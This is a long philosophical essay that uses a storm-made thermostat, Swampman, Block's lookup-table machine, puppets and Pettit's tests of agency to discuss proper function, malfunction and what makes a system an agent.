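Millikan says that none of Swampman's organs works properly or improperly unless some observer's interests supply a standard. A cannibal might make good soup from his brain, and in her view soup would then be as much the brain's function as thought. He isn't tall or short either, since those words compare people with their biological group and he has none.

This may look like just a decision about words. Karen Neander, who also defends selected functions, discussed the case in the same journal, in *Swampman meets swampcow* (1996). According to Millikan, Neander objects that philosophers should not meddle with the biologists' definition of a species, which clearly excludes Swampman from *Homo sapiens*. Millikan agrees about the biology but asks what depends on following the biologists' usage.

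Millikan's own answer relies on *real kinds*, which are groups whose members are alike for a good reason, so that people can learn about the rest by studying a few. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one frog, because frogs copy their genes from a common stock and selection removes most of the harmful changes. Human beings are a real kind for the same reason. Davidson and Swampman also belong to a very small real kind, because they have the same inner structure. But she argues that no useful kind includes both Swampman and people in general.

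Someone might object that humans generally salivate, so Davidson probably does, and so his replica probably does too. Millikan accepts the conclusion but says that the inference has to go through Davidson. Swampman resembles other people, but not because of whatever makes them resemble one another. Possible swamp people don't form a group of their own either, because we could get from any of them to an elephant or the Eiffel Tower by changing one molecule at a time. So if Swampman seems to be one of us, no science of human beings supports that impression.

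Millikan (2010) also gives a general reason to distrust such impressions. She argues in *On Knowing the Meaning; With a Coda on Swampman* that armchair analysis fails for basic empirical terms, because the criteria people share for applying them don't determine what they mean. If "function" is such a term, as her comparison with water suggests, a strong feeling that Swampman's heart has a function is weak evidence that it does.

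These arguments are less convincing for the thermostat. Millikan counts chairs and 1969 Plymouth Valiants as rough real kinds, so thermostats of one model should qualify too. If a magazine reports that one in fifty of them fails within five years, this applies to the storm-made one only because it happens to be a duplicate. But a repairer mostly needs to know how the metal strip bends as it warms, and that depends on the metal, which is the same in both devices however they were made. Neander's argument doesn't carry over, since no science defines thermostats by their descent. Only Millikan's narrower point remains, which is that knowing the physics of the strip isn't enough to know what the strip is supposed to do.

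So according to Millikan, welded contacts would not be a malfunction on the first day. More strangely, they would still not be one after a year of good service. Both branches of the definition in Millikan (1989) concern how a thing originated, and the storm neither copied earlier thermostats nor had a function of its own to pass on. If the householder liked the device so much that she had a workshop copy it, the copy would have the proper function of regulating the temperature, but the original still would not.

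This kind of result is fairly easy to accept for the first heart, which nobody alive has to deal with, but harder to accept for a device on one's own wall. Millikan could reply that the device has a function relative to the householder's interests. For a thermostat this isn't much of a concession, because people's interests also gave the factory-made ones their function.

### When the system keeps itself going

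On the organisational account, a part must belong to a self-maintaining system to have a function, but it needs no ancestors. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) look for the norms in the system's *current* organisation. Graham, who has come to prefer this account to the selection account, states it in terms of the part's own recent past. The part must have done something that helped to maintain the self-maintaining system it belongs to, and must still be there partly as a result. Swampman's heart would meet these conditions within minutes, once its muscle was living on oxygen that its own beats had delivered.

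On Graham's version, Swampman begins without functions, but Graham argues that he also begins without knowledge. His apparent memories are false, and he holds conclusions that he never reasoned his way to. He may seem to see a red ball rolling down a hill, but no light from it has reached his eyes yet. Graham thinks that by the time Swampman has looked around enough to know anything, his faculties may well have acquired the function of producing true beliefs. Trial-and-error learning could also give them functions.

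Sosa's objection would then need a period in which Swampman already has knowledge but his faculties don't yet have functions. Graham doubts that anyone has clear intuitions about so short a period. This weakens the objection considerably, especially as Sosa was surer that Swampman would have knowledge "not long after" his creation than "right away".

The reply works less well for the thermostat, which doesn't maintain itself. On the first day it keeps the room warm, but the warmth doesn't yet help maintain the thermostat. So it has no function, and it wouldn't be malfunctioning if its contacts welded together. After a year, the household might count as the self-maintaining system. The warmth makes the house fit to live in, so the householder stays, cleans the contacts and replaces a worn wire. The thermostat is still there partly because it kept the house warm. Artiga (2011), in *Re-Organizing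 Organizational Accounts of Function*, says that the account could be used in technology as well as biology, and Graham allows that the parts of an android or a whole society might have functions in this way.

But the account may now grant functions to too many things. Garson (2017) makes this objection in *Against Organizational Functions* and argues that three attempts to avoid it fail. For example, suppose the household's heater burns gas, and a crack in the wall happens to let in enough air to stop the fumes from poisoning the householder. She survives and looks after the house, so the crack, like the thermostat, is still there partly because of what it did. But it seems wrong to say that the crack was supposed to ventilate the room.

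The natural way to distinguish the thermostat from the crack is to say that she keeps the thermostat *for* the warmth and has never noticed the crack. That is a good answer, but it relies on her purposes, and if we appeal to those, we don't need the cycle of warmth and repairs. Graham says that a thing has an assigned function when someone consciously gives it a purpose, and she could do that on the day she moves in, before the cycle has begun.

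### Right by coincidence

Kenneth Boyce and Plantinga gave a different reply in 2012. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they compared Swampman to a *Gettier case*, in which someone has good grounds for a belief that is true only by luck. In their view, Swampman's beliefs lack warrant because his faculties are reliable only by accident. Boyce and Moon developed this into a condition on knowledge. A belief has warrant only if the proper function of at least some of the faculties that produce it explains why it is true, and does so because their design plan is good.

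They say "some" because a malfunction can be harmless or even helpful. If a drug disables the mechanism that would have closed someone's eyes for the night, he can still look at the clock and know that it is midnight.

Their main argument also uses a clock. As a prank, Gloria's sister takes a reliable clock off the wall, spins its hands wildly and hangs it up again without checking it. By luck it shows the right time. Gloria looks at it moments later and believes that it is almost noon. She is right, but she doesn't seem to know it. If she looked three hours later instead, the clock would have been running normally and could not easily be wrong. But it would be odd if she could get knowledge from it at three when she couldn't at noon. Boyce and Moon think the same about Swampman and about Liz with her rearranged brain, because chance set the mechanism and letting it run for a few hours doesn't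 change that.

A defender of reliability could look for a case in which the luck has lasted much longer. Boyce and Moon discuss Billy, an infant with a genetic defect that makes him believe red balls cease to exist when they go behind a screen. He is in a laboratory where a hidden laser destroys every red ball that goes behind one. His belief is true, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge. Tolly replies that this depends on how long Billy will stay. If in a week he is going home, where red balls survive behind screens, his way of forming beliefs is unreliable. If he will spend his whole life in the laboratory, it is less obvious that he doesn't know.

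Boyce and Moon respond with Sally, a healthy infant whom the same scientists will abduct in a week. At home, she correctly believes that a red ball behind the couch still exists. Surely she knows this, although she will soon be wrong about red balls all the time. The example shows that future errors don't prevent knowledge now, but it doesn't settle whether Billy has knowledge if he never leaves. Boyce and Moon admit that people feel more inclined to say he does in that case. They deny that he knows because he is still right only by coincidence, but this will persuade mainly those who already agree that coincidence prevents knowledge.

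Boyce and Moon also think that a belief can be true for a reason, rather than by coincidence, and still not be knowledge. Micha sees what looks like a vase on a pedestal. It is a hologram, but the pedestal projects whatever is hidden inside it, and there is a vase inside. His belief that there is a vase in front of him is true, and not by coincidence, but he doesn't know that there is one. They conclude that, for him to know, his belief must be true because his faculties are doing their job in the conditions they are for. Sosa could agree about Micha and say only that a trick pedestal is a bad situation for judging by eye, as a storm is for an archer.

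A thermostat has no beliefs, but its dial provides something similar. Someone at the factory adjusted the metal strip so that the contacts would hold the room at 20 °C when the dial pointed to 20. In the storm-made thermostat, the strip and the dial match by coincidence, like Gloria's clock and the time. If the householder trusts the dial on the day she moves in and concludes that the room is at 20 °C, she is right by luck.

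Waiting a year would not help if people hardly ever used the house, which is how Boyce and Moon describe the room with the clock. But suppose she also owns a good thermometer, looks at it often, and would have adjusted or replaced the thermostat if the two had disagreed. The storm still explains why the device was accurate to begin with, but she now has an accurate thermostat on her wall partly because she would not have kept an inaccurate one. Similarly, if Gloria's family checked the clock against the radio every evening and corrected it when necessary, she could learn the time from it even though her sister had once spun the hands wildly.

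In a footnote, Boyce and Moon welcome Graham's suggestion that feedback might keep Liz's lucky changes in place and so give her visual system new functions. For the thermostat, whether the householder checks it matters more than how long she has lived with it. If she never compared it with anything, and would not have noticed an error of four degrees, she would be no better placed after a year than on the day she moved in.

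The checks give the householder a reason to trust the dial's reading, but the thermostat can have a function without them. If the contacts weld together while the house is empty and it is 0 °C outside, the room warms to 30 °C, but this disrupts nobody's plans. If they weld a year later, she comes home to a 30 °C room and a broken thermostat. She has good reason to repair it, even though it has no manufacturer.

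## The puppet and the lookup table: good performance controlled from outside

A thermostat that nobody manufactured can still regulate a room by itself. A marionette, by contrast, is made on purpose, but its arm waves on stage only when somebody pulls a string. Sosa still holds that a puppet performs well if its limbs respond smoothly. But at least three things can go well or badly at once during a show, and the puppet's own performance is only one of them.

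Suppose a marionette plays a burglar picking a lock. The puppet's elbow is supposed to bend freely when a string goes up, the puppeteer is trying to make the movement look furtive, and the burglar in the story is trying to open a door. If the script has him drop his tools and wake the household, the burglar fails, but the puppeteer succeeds if she makes the fumbling look convincing. If she pulls the wrong string and the puppet salutes, she has made a mistake, but the puppet has moved as it should. If the elbow is rusty and the arm jerks, the fault is in the puppet, although the audience may well blame the puppeteer.

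A good puppet reproduces its puppeteer's mistakes as faithfully as her best work. Suppose her hand trembles, and a stiff shoulder joint happens to absorb the tremor. The gesture looks smooth, but the joint is still defective, and it will spoil the movement when her hand is steady.

The burglar succeeds only in the story, and even a rusty puppet can play a master burglar. The puppeteer's success is real, but it doesn't belong to the puppet, just as, for Aristotle, a correct sentence produced at another's prompting isn't the work of a grammarian. Himmelreich's *Agency and Embodiment* uses a modern case that gives a reason to credit the puppeteer. Twin Jim breaks a shed window by throwing a stone. Jim breaks one with a ball-shooting machine that he controls through a brain interface, without moving his body. Himmelreich argues that a change of tools should not affect whether there is an action.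 He also assumes that every action has an agent and that every agent has mental states. The machine has none, so the agent must be Jim.

Some philosophers define an agent's body by how it is used rather than by biology. On that view, which Himmelreich considers, the machine could count as part of Jim's body while he controls it. This would put Jim and the machine inside one boundary, but the machine itself would still not be an agent. Where to draw the boundary becomes important once the puppet's movements are good enough to deceive people.

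### The spider on strings

In a 1978 article, *The Problem of Action*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compares two ways a spider's legs can move. The spider may be walking, or a boy may have tied strings to its legs and be pulling them in a similar pattern. Frankfurt thinks this contrast is the same as the one between a person raising an arm and the arm merely going up, although a spider has no plans or reasons.

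The spider *guides* its movements in the first case but not in the second. Roughly, a creature guides a movement when it has a mechanism that is ready to correct the movement if something interferes. If a thread of the web gives way, the walking spider shifts its foot to another. When the boy moves the legs, any correction has to come from him.

The mechanism doesn't have to be correcting anything at the time. In another of Frankfurt's examples, a driver coasts downhill, satisfied with the car's speed and direction, and never touches the controls. The car is still under his guidance, because he would steer if it drifted. Similarly, the sound thermostat on the −10 °C night did just what the welded one did, but only the sound one would have opened its contacts if the room had got too warm.

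But correction isn't enough for action. A person's pupils widen as the light fades, and the body regulates this, but Frankfurt denies that the person is guiding it. So guidance has to belong to the creature as a whole, and that kind of guidance is hard to define. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) reviews later attempts to extend Frankfurt's idea to automatic and habitual actions, and finds the versions so far problematic. It recommends starting from another of his claims, that actions and mere bodily movements are inherently different.

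Defining guidance by what *would* happen also raises a problem. In a well-known example from 1969, Frankfurt imagined somebody who stands by, ready to make a person act in a certain way, but never intervenes because the person does it anyway. He concluded that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. Di Nucci argues that this example is incompatible with the guidance account. Suppose the boy keeps his strings slack while the spider walks where he wants it to, but is ready to pull them if it turns aside. The spider seems to be walking, yet its own corrections might never get the chance to work. Lewis's treatment of the guarded glass suggests an answer, that the spider keeps its mechanism, and so its guidance, until the boy actually pulls.

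The strings interfere with the spider's walking, but they are part of the marionette's normal conditions, and the marionette has no walk of its own for them to override. *Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) distinguishes the question of whether some stretch of behaviour is an exercise of a system's agency from the question of whether the system can act at all. The boy's strings raise the first question about the spider, but that question doesn't arise for the marionette because it can't act at all.

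### A body run from Mars

An observer could test the spider by breaking a thread and watching whether the foot finds another, but a boy who was quick and attentive enough could make the spider pass. Wong contrasts two approaches to agency. In the behavioural approach, we watch a system as a field biologist would watch an unfamiliar species. In the architectural approach, we look for the mechanism, as a physiologist would. If the control from outside were perfect, the field biologist would get the wrong answer however long she watched.

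In Christopher Peacocke's extreme version of the puppet, a computer on Mars uses radio to control a body that looks human and behaves just as a person would in any situation. Peacocke meant the case to refute the view that anything has thoughts if it behaves, and would behave in other situations, as a thinker does. The body meets this condition, but the computer that fits its behaviour to its circumstances is outside it.

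*Four Challenges to Functionalism*, a textbook chapter by David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, uses a similar case, in which distant puppeteers cause all the normal-seeming behaviour of a woman called Jane. Someone who cares only about behaviour might grant her a mind. They could easily deny her one, and keep most of their view, by requiring that something *inside* her connect what happens to her with what she does. Any mechanism that made the connection would do, just as anything that makes a signal bigger in the right way is an amplifier. The chapter calls this view input-output functionalism. Jane is not a counterexample to it, so its opponents needed a case in which the connection runs inside the body and there is still no mind.

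### Block's machine

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), supplied that case. His target is the claim that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The word "capacity" makes this harder to refute than a claim about actual responses. A paralysed person, or one who is pretending to be stupid, still has the capacity. Block's machine has it too, and works like this:

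1. A large team of programmers lists every sequence of sentences that people could type, one after another, in an hour. The list is finite, because English has finitely many words and nobody can type for more than an hour in an hour.
2. They keep only the sequences in which every second sentence is a sensible contribution. To make these convincing, they might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
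3. When somebody types a sentence A, the machine finds the sequences that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
4. When the person then types C, the machine finds the sequences that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It goes on in the same way until the hour is up.

The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it there. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about. He would still count Martians as intelligent if their mental mechanisms turned out to be very different from ours. He claims only that some mechanisms, including looking up a stored answer, are too simple to qualify.

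Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson reach the same verdict through chess. Suppose grandmasters prepare a chart with the best reply to every legal opening move, the best reply to every legal move after that, and so on. Anyone who owned the chart could play very good chess without being any good at chess, but would be helpless if one rule changed, unless the grandmasters had allowed for that. A person who can find a square root only by looking it up in a table is in a similar position. They then extend the example to a chart for a whole life, which lists every combination of light, pressure and so on that could reach the surface of a man called Jones over 150 years, with what he would do in response. A creature that looks like Jones and has this chart on a chip inside it is his *Blockhead* twin, and it would do whatever Jones would do in any situation.

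Such a chart is absurdly large. Block starts from an estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences and supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has about a hundred sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations. Block also describes a smaller version, which branches like a tree and stores just one reply to each thing the questioner might type. The number of branches then depends only on her fifty sentences, but it is still 10⁷⁵⁰. Physicists commonly put the number of particles in the observable universe at about 10⁸⁰. With one branch on each particle, the tree could cover only five questions.

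Block replies that the machine only needs to be conceivable. His opponents define intelligence as a capacity, so a possible machine that has the capacity but no intelligence refutes them, even if nobody could build it. Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition so that a system counts as intelligent only if it avoids this explosion of possibilities. But the amendment puts a condition on what happens inside the system, so accepting it concedes Block's point.

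The size of the table matters to anyone who has to judge a real device from outside. A machine that gives sensible answers to new questions for an hour can't be using a complete table, because that table would be too large to build. It might be using a smaller table with some tricks, as Block points out, or somebody might be answering by radio.

### Organisation somewhere else

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argue that both bodies respond well because of some organisation that fits responses to circumstances, and that this organisation lies outside the body. The marionette's is somewhere else in space, while the lookup machine's lies in the work the programmers did before the conversation began.

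Block also compares the lookup machine with a two-way radio. If an intelligent person is at the other end, the radio normally gives sensible replies, but it has no capacity to reply by itself, because that person has to hear each question. The lookup machine's programmers never hear the questions, and they could all be dead by the time somebody types the first sentence. So the machine does have the capacity to respond, unlike the radio and the marionette. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* insists that Blockhead is not a puppet, because what it does depends largely on how it is and not on what some puppeteer is doing.

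The lookup table is unintelligent because of what it lacks inside, whether or not it had programmers. In a footnote, Block imagines an identical machine produced by a cosmic accident, much as the storm made a thermostat. This machine has no programmers, so no earlier organisation explains its good answers, and they are a coincidence. Block says it would be just as unintelligent, since its processing is just as elementary. In the original machine, the programmers explain how it can respond so well despite what it lacks.

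*Four Challenges to Functionalism* tries to explain what the lookup table lacks. Thinking requires later thoughts to develop from earlier ones, and nothing in the table develops this way. A chess player's idea at move twenty usually depends on what she worked out at move twelve. The table's entries for move twenty were fixed before the game began, and the earlier moves determine only which one is used.

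This seems right about thinking, but we shouldn't demand as much of a thermostat. Everything a room thermostat has to do fits in a table with three lines, for temperatures below, above and inside the switching band. A digital thermostat that looked up its response in such a table would work well. We don't expect its later switching to grow out of its earlier switching. So control from a stored table can rule out intelligence without ruling out proper working. Control from a distance is different, because it can leave even a thermostat with nothing to do.

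### A wall unit with a technician

Suppose a wall unit has a dial and a pair of contacts but no sensor. A separate thermometer sends the room's temperature by radio to an office in another town, where a technician watches the reading and the position of the dial. With the dial at 20 °C, he presses a button to close the unit's contacts when the temperature falls to 19.5 °C, and another to open them when it rises to 20.5 °C. When it is 0 °C outside, the heater goes on and off sixteen times a day, as it did with the ordinary thermostat, and the room stays near 20 °C. If the householder turns the dial down to 10 °C, the heater stops. She could live with the unit for years without suspecting that a person operates it.

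Then the technician falls asleep for five hours. If he has just opened the contacts, the room cools from 20.5 °C to about 12.4 °C. If he has just closed them, it warms from 19.5 °C to about 23.6 °C. Whether the householder's unit is broken depends on what she counts as the unit.

| What goes wrong when the room should be at 20 °C | The wall unit alone, as a remote-controlled switch | The unit, thermometer, radio link and technician together |
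|---|---|---|
| The technician falls asleep | In order, but no signal comes | Not in order |
| The thermometer reads 4 °C too high | In order | Not in order |
| The unit's contacts weld together | Not in order | Not in order |
| It is −15 °C outside and the heater is too small | In order | In order |

The wall unit alone is like the marionette. It is supposed to move its contacts when a signal arrives, and it can do this well or badly. But the room's steady temperature is not its achievement, just as the burglar's furtive manner is not the puppet's. The larger system, which includes the technician, regulates the room. The technician's nap is a failure within that system, as drunkenness was a failure in the archer and not in the weather.

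Neither boundary is uniquely correct, and each gives definite verdicts, but it is a mistake to switch between them. A salesman might count the technician as part of the product when he claims that it holds a room within half a degree of 20 °C, and then as part of the surroundings when he explains why the warranty doesn't cover a cold room. If he sold the unit as a thermostat, its use plan includes leaving it alone, and it could never have controlled the temperature by itself. If he sold it as a remote-controlled switch, the switch works properly and the householder's complaint is about the service.

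Distance alone doesn't determine where the boundary goes. Block mentions an old "machine" whose answers came from a small person hidden inside it. If the technician crouched in a large cabinet on the wall, he would be inside the casing, but the switch would still depend on him. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson imagine an android whose behaviour comes from a computer, and they say it hardly matters if the computer is outside the body and connected by radio. An ordinary thermostat isn't a puppet just because its sensor is in the next room, on a long wire. "Outside in space" has to mean outside the system we are crediting, and something a few centimetres away can be outside that system.

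By the same reasoning, Peacocke's marionette might be one part of a thinker. If the computer on Mars works out what to do, the body, the computer and the radio link together may well have thoughts that the body alone lacks. But if the computer merely looks up each movement in a stored table, the combined system is another Blockhead and has no thoughts either.

The person inside the boundary needn't know what the whole system is doing. In Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's version of John Searle's Chinese room, a man in Dallas called Tex follows a book of English instructions for handling Chinese characters that mean nothing to him. His results go by radio to a robot, which walks around Kowloon and talks like a Cantonese speaker. They conclude that Tex doesn't understand Chinese but that the system made up of the robot, the book, the radio and parts of his brain does. Searle resisted conclusions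 of this kind, and it is bold to accept them about understanding, but they are hard to deny about heating. The technician's instructions might tell him only to press the left button when a needle enters the red zone. The system would still regulate the room's temperature, even if he didn't know that the needle shows a temperature or that there is a house.

### Somebody rigged every machine

An obvious objection is that, by this argument, no designed device deserves credit for anything it does. The technician decides when the remote-controlled unit switches, but an engineer also decided when the ordinary thermostat would switch, years before anyone installed it. If the programmers' work counts as organisation outside the lookup machine because they did it beforehand, the engineer's work seems to be outside the thermostat for the same reason.

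Block considers a version of this objection about intelligent machines. He replies that his argument doesn't rely on any principle that a machine's intelligence belongs to its designers. If people made an intelligent machine, they would presumably give it general ways of learning and solving problems, and the intelligence it showed would be its own. Parents contribute a great deal to a child's intelligence, but nobody concludes that the child's clever remarks are really the parents'. The lookup machine is different because somebody wrote each answer it gives.

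The reply suggests testing whether the system's own present organisation fits its responses to its circumstances, without anyone outside supplying each response as it is needed. An ordinary thermostat passes. The engineer settled how the contacts respond to temperature, but the metal strip handles this house and tonight's frost, which he knew nothing about. The remote-controlled unit fails because it switches only when the technician operates it. A unit that plays back a schedule he recorded last week also fails. Even if he used a perfect weather forecast and the room stays at 20 °C all week, the heater would have carried on as scheduled if somebody had left a window open. The marionette fails as a performer of gestures but passes as a set of joints, because the elbow that the carver shaped now bends freely as a result of its own structure.

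Block's machine also has a standing internal organisation, since its table is inside it, works without outside help and covers every question. So although such an organisation answers the complaint about thermostats, it isn't enough to make something a thinker. Block says the processing must also have a certain richness, perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem-solving, and admits he wishes he could say more about what that richness is. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson give a more definite requirement, that later thoughts grow out of earlier ones. Pettit builds his account of agency around the kind of organisation a system needs.

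Rigging is not what disqualifies a system. The lookup machine that came about by cosmic accident doesn't think, although nobody rigged it. Now suppose the technician gets tired of pressing buttons, drives to the house and connects a metal strip to the unit's contacts, as in an ordinary thermostat. If he then goes home and the room is still near 20 °C in the morning, the unit kept it there, even though he has rigged it more thoroughly than before.

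## The tidying robot and the digger wasp: when a working system is also an agent

A wall thermostat with its own metal strip can hold a room at 20 °C without a technician's help, so it deserves credit for the steady temperature, unlike the remote-controlled switch. Few people would call it an agent, but it is hard to say how much a device must use its own representations to count as one. The philosopher Philip Pettit approaches this problem through simple robots.

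The tidying robot finds objects that people have dropped in a kitchen and puts them in a bin. Pettit holds that it is an agent if, in suitable conditions, it reliably pursues this goal and is guided by reliable representations. Conditions are suitable when the lights are on, the battery is charged and nobody has left misleading pictures around. Suppose the robot bins 98 of every 100 dropped objects while the lights are on, but only 4 of every 100 in the dark. Its failures in the dark don't count against its agency, just as misses in a storm don't count against an archer's skill. So Pettit judges agency, like proper working, by what a system would do in its normal conditions.

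Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, adds that circumstances must be "normal by independent criteria". Without that restriction, any machine could qualify as an agent, just as any archer can hit a target one foot away. His example is a robot that sets fallen glasses, cups and bottles upright on a table. It has to scan the table, find a bottle on its side, and adjust its approach to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction. Certain lighting may mislead it about where the bottle is, which Pettit counts as a failure in forming beliefs. It may also knock a bottle off the edge of the table, which is a failure in acting on its beliefs.

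The lighting is a good excuse for the robot's failure, but the table's edge is a weaker one, since every table has an edge and people often leave bottles there. If the manufacturer told owners to keep bottles ten centimetres from the edge, the fall would be the owner's fault. If not, most owners would say the robot was badly designed. Pettit doesn't say what the independent criteria are, but for a manufactured robot they could come from the plan for using it.

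A misleading picture makes the robot fail in a different way than a flat battery does. If the kitchen floor has a lifelike fork printed on it, the robot rolls up and tries to pick it up, which would be the right thing to do if the fork were real. But a thermostat with a lamp under its sensor also does what would be right if the room were as warm as the sensor. If we call the state of its sensor a representation, the thermostat seems to be an agent too. Pettit doesn't want that result, and in 2009 he set out three tests that the pattern in a system's behaviour has to pass.

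### Failures with causes

One test of agency is that the system's failures must have identifiable causes rather than be random. If the kitchen robot leaves two objects in a hundred on the floor, and both are clear glass that its camera can't detect, the exceptions fit the claim that it is trying to tidy. A machine that wanders about opening and closing its gripper at random might also drop a few objects in the bin, but nothing distinguishes those occasions from the rest, so it has no goal that it could fail to reach.

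The test is more plausible if it requires only that *most* failures, rather than all, have a cause that explains them. A robot might drop one object in a hundred because of random electrical noise, then turn round and pick it up again. It would still be pursuing its goal, just as a superb archer is when she misses one shot in a hundred for no reason anyone can find.

### The wasp and the moved cricket

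The pattern must also survive changes of context. The digger wasp *Sphex* is Pettit's example of something that fails this test. The female paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to the edge of her burrow. She leaves it there, goes inside to inspect, comes out and pulls it in. If somebody moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she drags it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again. If they move it again, she repeats the routine.

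The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who described this experiment in the nineteenth century, moved one wasp's cricket about forty times and got the same response each time. Elsewhere he found wasps that stopped making the extra inspection after two or three trials and dragged the cricket straight in. The wasp in the philosophical example is therefore more rigid than some real ones, and the verdict on her applies to the routine as philosophers describe it.

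Pettit's other example comes from John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of squares that are either live or dead. At each step, a live square stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead square becomes live if exactly three are. Some patterns seem to act. A *glider*, for instance, is five live squares that re-form one square further along a diagonal every four steps, as if it were heading somewhere. But if someone switches off any one of the five squares in the shape people usually draw, the rest either die out or settle into a pattern that stays in place. Pettit argues that a pattern this fragile isn't pursuing anything.

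The dark excuses the robot's failure because the robot has no information about where the objects are. Moving the cricket is also an abnormal condition, since hardly anyone in nature does this while the wasp is underground, but it doesn't excuse her failure. She can see the cricket well enough to fetch it, and she inspected the burrow a moment ago, yet neither fact changes what she does next. She is limited by how her behaviour is organised. On the selection account, she isn't even malfunctioning, since her routine fills burrows with crickets in the conditions it evolved for. This can still be a failure of agency, because agency requires a system to cope with some new conditions, while proper function requires success only in normal ones.

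Pettit does not specify how many. In the later article he excludes a sunflower that reliably turns towards the sun, because an agent must cope with variations more significant than the changing angle of the sun. He applies the same idea to strangers on a beach who successfully act together, forming a human chain to save a drowning child. Nothing in how they are organised determines what they would have done as a group if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff, so Pettit counts them only as people who acted together once. He counts a company or a church as an agent because it has procedures for working out what to do in a new situation.

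### The heating system

The remaining test is that the pattern must hold despite differences in how it is realised inside the system. Pettit says a heating system passes the tests about causes and contexts but fails this one.

The verdict makes sense for the thermostat with the metal strip. Someone who knows how the strip moves the contacts learns nothing more from hearing that the system wants the room to be at 20 °C. If the strip breaks, nothing else takes over to keep the room at that temperature. A person who wants to be warm, by contrast, may put on a jumper, shut a window or light a fire, and different events in her brain may lead to each. Her goal explains what these actions have in common, which a description of any one chain of events would leave out.

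The verdict is less secure when software controls the heating, because the system's pattern can then survive differences inside it. Suppose a program controls the same 6 kW heater, using three sensors and acting on the middle reading. If a lamp warms one sensor by 4 °C, the readings are 20, 20 and 24, and the room stays at 20 °C, whereas the thermostat with one sensor let the room fall to 16 °C. If a sensor breaks and reads 0 °C, the middle reading is still right. The manufacturer can also move the program to another chip without changing what it does.

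Whether that is enough depends on what the test requires. It might require only that differently built systems could produce the same pattern. In that case, heating systems passed the test long before software, because some manufacturers used metal strips and others used capsules of gas that expand as they warm. Or it might require this particular system to keep its pattern when something inside it changes. The program does fairly well by that standard, but so does a thermostat with a spare wire on a spring, and adding a spare wire surely doesn't make a thermostat an agent.

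A better interpretation is that the goal has to explain something that the mechanism leaves unexplained. The program with three sensors then fails, as Pettit would want. All it does is switch the heater on below 19.5 °C and off above 20.5 °C, whatever chip it runs on, and a goal adds no more to that rule than it added to the metal strip. But the program now fails because it has only one way of pursuing its goal, and that limitation has little to do with what the program is made of. A more flexible program might close the blinds, start a second heater or send the owner a message about an open window, depending on the forecast and on what had worked before. The owner could predict a great deal from its goal without knowing which of these it would do, and it would be much closer to the kitchen robot.

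This suggests that the thermostat should have failed the test of changed contexts. It copes with variation in one quantity, temperature, much as the sunflower copes with variation in one angle. The 2023 article's flexibility requirement excludes both without treating software as a special case.

### If prediction is all there is

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett would not expect a sharp line between agents and other systems. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises his three ways of understanding a system. An observer taking the *physical stance* works out how far a thermostat's metal strip bends at 19 °C. From the *design stance*, she assumes the thermostat will work as its designer intended, and expects the contacts to close at 19.5 °C. From the *intentional stance*, she treats it as having beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will act in whatever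 way would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. For Dennett, a system is an agent to the extent that predicting its behaviour from the intentional stance works well and is worth doing.

The intentional stance works for a thermostat but saves no effort, since the designer's rule is just as short. It saves a great deal of effort with the kitchen robot. If a spoon falls behind a chair, the robot's owner can predict that it will go round the chair without knowing anything about its motors or code. The stance works for the wasp until somebody moves the cricket. An observer who thinks that the wasp wants the cricket in the burrow, and that she knows the burrow is clear, will then wrongly predict that she pulls it straight in. Dennett accepted that such differences are a matter of degree, and denied that there is a magic moment at which a gradually improved thermostat becomes something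 that really represents the world.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) comes close to saying that agency is only in the observer's mind. It argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that any measure of it shows only how well a formal model fits the system it models. Abel and colleagues give a reason not to read too much into such a fit. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C fits the goal of setting it to 20 °C, and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. It is also known that a goal assigning zero value to every outcome is consistent with anything a system does, because no action can be a mistake if no outcome is better than another. Behaviour alone is therefore never enough to identify a goal, and an observer needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

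But although the observer chooses the model, how well it fits depends on the system. Someone who thinks the broken thermostat is pursuing whatever temperature the dial shows will predict that the heater will stop when she turns the dial down. It doesn't stop, and the same model fails for anyone else who tries it.

Dennett's view is weaker at explaining *why* the predictions work. An observer could predict Block's lookup machine very well by crediting it with beliefs, and her success would not reveal that it was looking up its replies in a table. Pettit's test of a system's inner workings is at least meant to exclude patterns that hold for the wrong reason.

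### Standards that the system gives itself

In a 2009 article on defining agency, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde define an agent as an individual, distinct from its surroundings, that is the source of its own actions and regulates them by norms. The norms must arise from the system's own activity of keeping itself going, as on the organisational account of functions. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has something at stake, since it will die if it doesn't find food.

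By this criterion, the thermostat has no norm of its own. If the room falls to 5 °C, the people in the house get cold, but the thermostat is no worse off. Adding software, or a dozen ways of heating the room, would not give it a norm. The kitchen robot doesn't have one either, however good it is at finding spoons. It may keep itself running by driving to its charging station when the battery runs low, but it doesn't repair or rebuild itself, and nothing about its own survival makes a spoon in the bin better than a spoon on the floor. Its owner might throw it away if it stopped tidying, but her reason for keeping a good robot is not a norm of the robot's own.

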